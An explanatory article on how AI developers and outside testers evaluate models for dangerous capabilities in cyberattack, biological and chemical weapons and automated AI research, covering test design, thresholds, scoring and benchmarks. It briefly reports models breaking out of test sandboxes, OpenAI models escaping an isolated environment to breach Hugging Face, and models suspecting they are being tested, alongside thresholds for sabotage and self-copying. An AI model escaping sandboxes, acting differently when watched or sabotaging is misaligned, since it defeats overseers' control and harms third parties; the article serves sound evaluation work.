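# Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities in coding, autonomous tasks, search and image input

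## What these tests measure and who runs them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would materially help cause severe harm, either by assisting a person or by acting on its own. AI companies run such tests before they release a model, and contractors, non-profits and government institutes run others. Most tests concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, or the automation of AI research. Companies use the results to decide who may use a model and what protections it needs.

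*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is an early and influential account of testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. It is concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable shock to the social and political order. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, persuasion, deception, AI development and self-proliferation (roughly, a model's ability to escape its developer's control and keep copies of itself running).

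Industry testing has concentrated on a shorter list of capabilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body of large AI developers, describes tests of capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automated cyberattacks and autonomous AI research. Some developers also test for deception. OpenAI rates its recent models in similar categories. In a report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity and "High" both in biology and chemistry and in AI self-improvement. These ratings are capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards.

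### Ability, inclination and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries. Shevlane and colleagues left the question of whether it would do so unprompted to "alignment evaluations", which test a model's propensities. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that the model itself applied them harmfully. Testers can follow this rule without guessing at motives, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint statement by AI researchers, points out that estimating how likely the harm is requires considering them.

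Safeguard tests cover the refusals, filters and monitoring that stand between a user and an ability the model has.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested whether its models could find 1,829 software flaws that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, while Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off.

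To test whether its models were inclined to break out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in one it had deliberately weakened. The model could solve most of them only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5. Anthropic also reported that its safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor, and said the protection was as robust as before.

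These numbers are not interchangeable. Fewer blocked requests are good for ordinary users, but the count does not measure how often a determined attacker gets through. Testers have to attack the filters to measure that. The sandbox figure fell while ability rose, so lack of skill probably does not explain the fall. However, Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and a model that suspects a test may behave differently in other settings.

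Safeguard tests have become more important as models have become more capable. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described the argument companies had relied on until then, that a model is safe to release if it cannot do dangerous things. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that tests models, explained that once models could do such things, companies would have to justify release by their countermeasures. Cybersecurity has reached that point, since a company that rates its own model "Critical" can hardly argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities.

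### General skills and risk areas

Coding, long autonomous work, web and database search, and reading images are general skills. Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and automated AI research are risk areas, and each draws on several skills. Shevlane and colleagues left generally useful skills, such as browsing the internet, off their list of dangerous capabilities, though they acknowledged that these skills could contribute to the dangers on it. A high programming score therefore does not by itself show that a model is dangerous.

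General scores are more useful for ruling danger out. If a new model consistently scores lower than one that a developer has already judged safe enough to release, the Frontier Model Forum accepts this as evidence that the new model's risk is also acceptable. The developer can then save its more expensive tests for stronger models.

The table sorts tests by the skill each one depends on most. Its main source is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compared what eight developers had disclosed about tests of models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The entry on literature review comes from an exercise with teams of experts, which thezvi discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

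| General skill | Cyberattack | Biological and chemical weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Short computational-biology tasks | Software engineering and debugging |
| Autonomous work | Operations across a simulated network | Long virology tasks | Replicating papers, training models |
| Search and databases | Gathering information about a target | Literature review by expert teams using a model | None listed |
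| Image input | None listed | Troubleshooting virology experiments | None listed |

In this comparison, image tests appear only under biology, and xAI used a text-only version of its virology test. Developers rarely test search as a separate skill, and Google DeepMind dropped two tasks from an AI research suite because of security concerns about internet access. The companies differ widely in how much they disclose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described tests in all the risk areas, xAI covered weapons and cyberattack, Meta gave few details, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud mentioned no such tests.

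### One test from start to finish

The British government's AI Security Institute makes extensive use of capture-the-flag exercises, which it explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Testers hide a "flag" in a computer system, and the model can reach it only by solving a security problem. The difficulty can vary widely. For example, the Future of Life Institute lists sets that Google DeepMind graded as undergraduate, graduate and professional level.

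Testers then give the model tools. For its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic supplied a terminal, a code editor and standard security-testing programs inside a sandbox. A language model by itself only produces text, so testers also need a harness, which is software that passes the model's commands to the machine, returns the output and prompts the model for the next step. The model and harness together form an agent, which can work through a problem over many steps.

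The testers then try to get the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. They may reword the instructions, adjust the model's settings or train it further on similar tasks. Since a refusal can hide an ability, they may also need a way around the safeguards. Some developers do this by testing a "helpful-only" variant, which does not refuse requests the way the public version does. Practice on the test tasks would inflate the score, so the AI Security Institute uses separate tasks for practice.

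The agent then attempts the task, sometimes many times. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes Newton Cheng of Anthropic launching a thousand copies of a program in 2024, each instructed to hack a simulated target. Within minutes, one copy reported that its approach had "worked perfectly". In a capture-the-flag test, such a report doesn't affect the score, because the scoring program checks only whether the agent has captured the flag. Open-ended questions, which are common in biology, have no flag to check, so experts write a rubric and a second model grades the answers against it. Testers first calibrate that model's grades against those of human experts.

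A score of 40% is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which is how well people do on the same tasks. That baseline depends on how much time the participants had, whether they could use the internet, whether they were paid to do well, and how much they knew. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, a baseline from professionals is the wrong comparison.

Developers usually publish the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare expert talent needed to make a novel one. Drawing such conclusions from test scores takes more judgment than any other part of the process. Reviewing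 the next model's card, thezvi objected that readers could not tell how much higher a score would have had to be to change Anthropic's mind. The AI Security Institute says its long-term aim is to set such thresholds in advance.

Quick automated tests take the institute a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. It warns against basing strong claims on these tests alone and treats a surprising result as a reason to bring in experts or run trials with people. Results need particular caution when a model fails a test. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour that testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

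### Counting repeated attempts

A model's output varies from run to run, so testers often allow several tries at each task. They write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05 and k = 30, the chance of thirty failures in a row is 0.95^30, or about 0.21, so pass@30 is about 0.79. A model that fails nineteen times out of twenty will therefore probably succeed at least once in thirty tries. How much this matters depends on the threat. An attacker who works on a private copy of some software can retry easily and see when an attempt has worked. The single-attempt figure is a better guide for someone who has to commit weeks of laboratory work to one answer.

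The runs also have to be independent of each other. Fresh runs from the same starting point nearly are, but runs in which the agent keeps notes from earlier failures are not.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and it is misleading when p is an average over many tasks. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives OpenAI's figures for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. With p = 0.559 and k = 4, the formula would predict 96%.

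The gap arises because tasks differ in difficulty. If a model always solves half of the tasks in a set and never solves the other half, its average is 50% after one try and still 50% after four, but the formula would give 94%. Testers should therefore calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results.

### Who runs the tests

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could replace this, because a company's own researchers know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders. Anthropic, for instance, has a Frontier Red Team that does this work. Developers also bring in outside specialists.

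Several of these specialists are private companies. Irregular tests models for cyberattack capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, it developed 23 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges with Anthropic, and it assessed GPT-5 for OpenAI under its earlier name, Pattern Labs. Deloitte helped Anthropic build long virology tasks. EquiStamp builds and runs evaluations on contract.

Gray Swan is a venture-backed start-up whose main business is safeguards. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance among the start-up's clients. About 15,000 security specialists use Gray Swan's online arena to try to make models misbehave.

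Scale AI, a private company known mainly for preparing training data, has a research lab that writes tests. The company says the lab has worked on hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity and on agents that browse the web. Scale AI's customers are model builders, and it also agreed to develop tests with the US government's AI Safety Institute.

METR and SecureBio are non-profits. METR specialises in testing models on long autonomous tasks and AI research. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, and it became independent in December 2023, according to Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Developers invite METR to test their models but do not pay it. It does get access to unreleased models and some free computing, according to a METR report quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio covers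 biology, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have used its tests or had it assess their models.

The government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and took its present name in February 2025. It tests for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomous action and weak safeguards. CAISI succeeded the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Department of Commerce. It concentrates on risks to national security. Companies give both bodies early access to models under voluntary agreements.

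Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside testers of every kind often get limited access and little time. OpenAI promised outside researchers "employee level" access in 2026, but its pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

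## Which capabilities could lead to catastrophe, and how a threat becomes a test

Designers of dangerous-capability tests usually start with a harm and work backwards to a task. They first write a threat model, which describes who would cause the harm, with what resources, through which steps, and with what outcome. They then look for the step where this actor would most likely fail, and test whether a model's help would let the actor complete it.

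### From a harm to a task

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pictures a harm as a gate and an actor's resources as a ladder. Every actor starts with some rungs, such as money, expertise, materials or access, and a model may supply others. A state weapons programme starts with many more rungs than a lone amateur, so the same model may complete the programme's ladder but leave the amateur's far too short. The gate's height represents only how hard the harm is to achieve, so a harm with a low gate can still be terrible.

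Musheno considers an impressive skill a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. He wants evaluators to record what the model changes (speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise required), which human and physical obstacles remain, and whether the same skill helps defenders.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages, from the first idea to release, and OpenAI tests whether a model can supply critical information at each stage. Subject experts wrote the tests, some of which cover laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI decides in advance what score on its automated tests would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside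 specialists, before it makes its recommendation.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what the actor could already do with existing tools, such as search engines, textbooks and ordinary software. If a student could find an answer in a library within an hour, a model that gives it in a minute does little more than save time. The model matters much more if the answer usually has to come from a specialist the student could never recruit.

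This comparison needs a date, because ordinary tools now include AI. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) compares them with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). If developers compared each model only with the one before it, every step could look negligible while the total increase grew large. A fixed date avoids this problem, but the baseline becomes harder to recreate every year, as fewer people work without AI.

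Companies also use "marginal risk" for a comparison with other developers' models. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, say publicly that it is making the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, when such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

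The two comparisons can give opposite results. A model may help a novice much more than a library does, but hardly more than a rival's model already on sale. Uplift tests measure how much a model helps an actor beyond the tools they already had, while the comparison with rivals is about how much one company can reduce the risk by withholding its model.

### A worked example

Suppose a group has to complete five steps to cause some harm, and its chances of completing each step, once the earlier ones are done, are 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. Its chance of completing all five is the product, 0.0025, or 1 in 400. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate.

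| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| Model helps with steps 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0081 |
| Model helps with step 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0125 |

Raising a step's probability of success from p to q multiplies the total probability by q/p. Help with the first two steps multiplies the total by 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24, while help with the fourth step multiplies it by 5. Even perfect help with the first two steps would bring the total only to 0.01. A model could score 100% on tests of those steps and still add less risk than a model that gets the group through step 4 half the time, so testers look for the obstacle that stops the actor.

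The simple product can mislead, though, partly because steps can depend on each other. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and always complete steps 1 and 2, while the other half always fail at both. The average success rate for each step is 0.5, and multiplying the two gives 0.25, but half of the groups complete both steps. A model can create the same kind of link by helping with every step at once. If it made each of the five steps just 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the total would rise to about 0.019, more than the big improvement at step 4 achieved.

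Ten independent tries at step 4 would also raise the chance of passing it from 0.1 to about 0.65 by the pass@k formula, and the overall chance of success to about 0.016, even without a model. This assumes the group can keep trying after a failure and doesn't get caught.

A model might also show the group a way around step 4. If the other steps stayed the same, the overall probability of success would become 0.025, ten times the original figure. A test of whether the model can perform step 4 would not detect this. The calculation also covers only one group. If a model led ten times as many groups to try without changing any of the probabilities, the expected number of successes would rise tenfold.

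### How companies word their thresholds

Companies define their capability thresholds mostly in words. OpenAI has two levels. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" if it poses a meaningful risk of opening a qualitatively new route to such harm. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

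The table condenses OpenAI's wording from April 2025 and Anthropic's from July 2026. Anthropic's system cards use the labels CB-1 and CB-2 for its two thresholds on chemical and biological weapons.

| Risk area | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes the whole production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and deploy, potentially catastrophic weapons. CB-2: substitutes for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to novel ones |
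| Cyberattack | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Without human intervention, finds unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | No threshold |
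| AI research | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Acts as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, sustained for several months | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation |

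OpenAI's wording may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra the first model to meet the Critical cyber threshold, which its *Path to Astra* (2026) still described in almost the same words.

The threat model behind CB-2 is a well-resourced team, for instance one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, that lacks a world-leading specialist. Anthropic supposes there are perhaps hundreds of these specialists. A model reaches the threshold if it lets the team do without one at every stage from designing an agent to deploying it. An older Anthropic threshold, which METR quotes, covered models that could substantially help state programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its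 record of policy changes that it revised the novel-weapons threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern".

Anthropic calls acceleration in AI research "dramatic" when overall AI capabilities improve at double the earlier rate. It compares the pace both with what it would have expected and with the fastest extended progress it saw before AI contributed significantly to the research. Automation must also plausibly be largely responsible, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

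Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding condition because it means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling the research staff's productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because twice the input does not always produce twice the progress. OpenAI's corresponding test requires a fivefold speed-up, but it measures the time between model generations, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

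Anthropic has a further threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. A system meets it if it is also skilled enough at subterfuge that it could plausibly commit sabotage and make a later catastrophe much more likely. The threshold therefore depends on where the company uses the model as well as what the model can do.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow one of them. The version METR quoted in December 2025 had three groups of levels, covering misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. A model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help in reference scenarios to cause additional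 expected harm "at severe scale".

Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" are vague enough that two companies could interpret the same test results differently. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold.

### What counts as severe

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Shevlane and colleagues used a similar figure for economic damage but tens of thousands for deaths. Anthropic describes catastrophic risk more broadly, citing "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. For CB-2, it means weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

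"Expected harm", Google DeepMind's phrase, is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A small rise in the chance of an enormous disaster can therefore count as much as a large rise in the chance of a lesser one.

These definitions affect which risks get a threshold. A cyberattack that cost $300 billion would be severe by OpenAI's definition even if nobody died and the world's institutions kept working as before, but it might not be catastrophic by Anthropic's. This may be partly why Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no cyber threshold, although METR had listed cyber operations among the threats in an earlier version of the policy. Anthropic still tests its models for cyber skills and puts safeguards on them.

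### Why three risks come first

METR compared twelve companies' safety policies in December 2025. Eleven covered biological weapons in some form, ten covered cyber-offence and six covered automated AI research, but only two listed persuasion or manipulation. The companies did not reach these positions independently. For example, OpenAI says Meta's framework helped inform its criteria for choosing risks.

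OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Net new means the actor could not already cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, without advanced AI. OpenAI's list includes biology, cyberattack and AI research, but the case for each is different.

Biology is a concern because a single successful attack might kill a very large number of people. OpenAI warns that a new biological agent with high mortality and easy transmission could kill millions, and that society would have few defences against it.

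Cyberattack is the most immediate risk because models can already do much of the work of an attack. It can also weaken protection against the other risks. OpenAI worries that if a model can get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, OpenAI might not be able to track or control anything else the model does.

AI research harms nobody directly, but Anthropic gives it a high priority because faster research could bring on all the other threats very quickly. OpenAI fears that its methods of oversight would fall behind as research sped up. This case depends more on forecasts than the other two, since researchers disagree about how much automation would speed up progress.

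Any ranking therefore depends on how one weighs the size of a disaster against its likelihood. Cyberattacks rank first if near-term likelihood matters most, and biological threats rank first if the death toll does. AI research ranks near the top only if one accepts that a large acceleration is reasonably likely.

### Digital and physical obstacles

A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, where a model can use the same code, terminals and networks as a human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Musheno says that developers can improve cyber skills quickly because a computer can check whether code works. For the same reason, testers can have a model attempt a complete attack inside a simulation.

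To cause biological harm, someone must still obtain materials, carry out laboratory work, recognise what has gone wrong and try again. Musheno uses a study published in 2026 to show how much work remains after the digital part. Experts with specially adapted models and a laboratory used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 were viable. He also cites a trial in which models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed multi-stage laboratory work, although another study had found that models helped with writing protocols.

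A biological threat has several steps that are unlikely to succeed, and written advice alone may hardly improve those odds. Testers also cannot safely run the whole sequence, so they have to test parts of it and use harmless substitutes. A high score on a biology test is therefore harder to translate into risk than a completed attack in a cyber simulation.

The physical obstacles may not last. OpenAI's Critical threshold already covers a model that completes the production cycle through connected equipment. The obstacles also depend on policy, such as rules that require companies selling synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. Musheno writes that the US government still had not finished the update to its screening framework that was due in August 2025.

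The damage from a successful break-in depends on what the system controls and how quickly its owners can recover, so not every break-in leads to a catastrophe. Defenders can also use AI. After the July attack, Hugging Face reported using it to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

### Persuasion, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons

OpenAI once had a Critical threshold for persuasion, which described content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief. It dropped the category in 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It still restricts political campaigning with its products and investigates influence operations.

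The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. He agrees that society has to respond to much of the problem but does not think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. In OpenAI's favour, Musheno notes that a model can produce propaganda in bulk but cannot supply the audience that makes it influential. But persuasion can also be one step in another attack, as when an attacker tricks an employee into giving away a password. OpenAI includes such deception in its research on long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

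A company that leaves persuasion out of one policy may still consider it harmful. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in 2026 to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, covers harmful manipulation. It also covers nuclear and radiological threats alongside chemical and biological ones.

OpenAI's main list puts chemical weapons in the same category as biological weapons, which the company considers potentially more severe. OpenAI prioritizes biology tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category. The argument for testing chemistry separately is that a model's knowledge may be uneven, so good results in virology do not show how much it could help with a chemical weapon.

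OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a secondary list of "research categories" in 2025. It reasoned that the necessary expertise is substantial and classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that no one can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. This argument is strong for individuals and small groups, but weaker for a state that already has scientists, industry and a civilian nuclear programme. According to Musheno, David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue in a 2025 paper that AI could lower the remaining technical barriers for such states. Musheno adds that AI might also, in theory, make secret work harder to detect.

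The same secondary list includes a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. OpenAI says its threat models for this risk are not yet mature enough for full tracking. A risk has to be measurable to join the main list, so even one with very large potential harm can be left off because nobody has a good test for it.

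## Written question tests of hazardous knowledge

Much of the evidence about AI models and biological weapons comes from written questions. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reviewed the biology tests that companies reported for their latest models. It found that automatically graded question tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Such tests are easy to repeat, and testers can compare their scores across models and over time.

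### Writing and scoring the questions

A good question has an answer that specialists agree on but a search engine will not find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a question set called TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write out laboratory procedures they had used themselves, and to change several steps significantly if a procedure came from a publication. The scientists then wrote three questions about each procedure. Each question describes a realistic mistake and the failed result, and the model has to find and correct the mistake. After independent experts reviewed the work, the set had 156 questions on 52 procedures.

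OpenAI wrote another set with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Many of its 60 questions test tacit knowledge, which people pick up from practice or colleagues rather than from papers. OpenAI has not published the questions, which helps keep them out of models' training data.

The answer format affects what a score means. If a question offers four answers and one is correct, a model that knows nothing will be right about 25% of the time. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its expected score is

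score = k + (1 − k)/4

so a score of 60% corresponds to knowing only about 47% of the answers.

In a multiple-response question, the model must mark every true statement in a list and gets no credit for a partly correct set. Flipping a coin for each of n statements gets the whole set right with probability 1/2^n, or about 6% for four statements and 0.1% for ten. Even a specialist who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time will get six independent statements all right only 53% of the time (0.9^6). A score of 55% can therefore be excellent on a multiple-response test, even if it would be mediocre on a test where the model picks one of four options.

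Open questions offer no list of answers to choose from, so guessing hardly helps. SecureBio grades one of its tests with rubrics that list points an answer must contain and points it must not contain. The second list should stop a model from earning credit by mentioning every possibility. The weakness of open questions is that the score depends on how well the rubric's writers anticipated correct answers, and on the grader's judgment.

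### WMDP and its proxy questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) was an early attempt at a public test of hazardous knowledge. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Publishing questions about the most dangerous information would have spread it, so the designers started from threat models in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry and wrote multiple-choice questions about what they called "precursors, neighbors, and components" of hazardous information. They also removed sensitive and export-controlled material. The March 2024 version had 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

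The questions work as proxies because a model that knows the surrounding material well probably knows some of the dangerous material too. WMDP's designers mainly wanted to support research on "unlearning", which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. A method succeeds if the model's WMDP score falls while its scores on general tests stay the same.

Companies later used parts of WMDP to measure danger, though it is less suited to that. Ho and Berg thought many of its questions resembled a science quiz more than real tasks. A student who has read widely could do well on such a quiz without being able to plan an experiment.

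### SecureBio's text tests

From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the company's filter for biological content switched off. It gave the later version three text-only tests:

- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers practical methods that a panel of experts considered essential for any molecular biology laboratory.
- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with a few groups of viruses that experts considered especially worrying for misuse.
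- World Class Biology has 96 open questions on advanced topics, including experimental design. SecureBio says only a handful of specialists have the knowledge it tests.

SecureBio modelled the first two on its Virology Capabilities Test, which also uses images. The table adds scores for two later OpenAI models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the molecular biology score for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published the other later scores, which leave out questions the model refused.

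| Test | GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | GPT-5.5 compared with human experts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | Above all of them | About 60% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | Above all of them | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| World Class Biology | 53.2% | Above all but one, who answered only two questions | 67.6% | 61.6% |

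GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher than every human expert on each test, except for one expert on World Class Biology who answered only two questions and got both right. The experts often answered only some of the questions, and anyone who answers just two has a fair chance of a perfect score. A model with broad knowledge can also beat a specialist more easily when the questions range beyond the specialist's field.

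Small differences between models need similar caution. SecureBio reports the World Class Biology score as 53.2% ± 0.6 points over at least ten runs. A margin that narrow can only describe variation between runs on the same 96 questions. If each question is marked right or wrong, the standard error from the choice of questions is √(0.53 × 0.47/96), or about five points, so a different set of 96 equally difficult questions could easily shift the score by that much. Comparing two models on identical questions removes some of this uncertainty, but a gap of two or three points is still weak evidence about their knowledge of biology in general.

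Newer models don't always score higher. Astra is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol but scored six points lower on World Class Biology. GPT-5.5 also scored below three older OpenAI models on this test, although each of those refused about 16% of the questions and SecureBio scored them only on the ones they answered.

### ProtocolQA and OpenAI's thresholds

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. It is part of LAB-Bench, a collection of biology tests by the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question presents a common published procedure with a serious error inserted, and describes the result. The model then says how to fix the procedure.

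OpenAI turned 108 of the original multiple-choice questions into short-answer questions, which are harder because the model can't recognise the correct fix in a list. It gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The 80th percentile of their scores was 54%, roughly the score of the fourth-best scientist. OpenAI treats a model reaching that score as a sign that it may have reached the company's High threshold.

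The September 2026 system card has results for three models in the GPT-6 family. The table shows their results on ProtocolQA, OpenAI's two other text tests for the same threshold, and SecureBio's virology test.

| Test | Expert mark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as correct | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
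| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

OpenAI calculated the expert baselines in different ways. For TroubleshootingBench, it again used the 80th percentile score, here among 12 experts. For the tacit-knowledge test, it used the answer most experts chose on each question, which was right 80% of the time. The majority baseline is a demanding standard because a group's majority answer is often better than a typical member's.

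Astra passed that standard only because OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, which raised its score from 63.3% to 90%, a difference of 16 of the 60 questions. OpenAI treats the higher figure as an upper bound because a model that refuses a question may or may not know the answer.

ProtocolQA is the only one of the four High tests on which Astra scored below the expert mark. This is odd, because Astra beat the expert mark on TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures are not available online, while ProtocolQA uses procedures that anyone can look up. If the two tests measured the same skill, one would expect the opposite. The marking may be part of the explanation, since a faulty procedure can have several sensible fixes and a short-answer key may not list them all, although this would lower the experts' scores too.

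Ho and Berg also weren't sure that the errors question writers inserted into ProtocolQA resemble the ones people make in the lab. They pointed out that someone following a published procedure could look up the correct version. The test may therefore measure a model's general usefulness in a laboratory more than the help it would give an attacker.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates models. Models that score 98% and 99% may differ greatly in ability, but the test has no questions hard enough to show it. Mistakes in the answer key can cause saturation well below 100%, since even a perfect model would lose marks on the affected questions.

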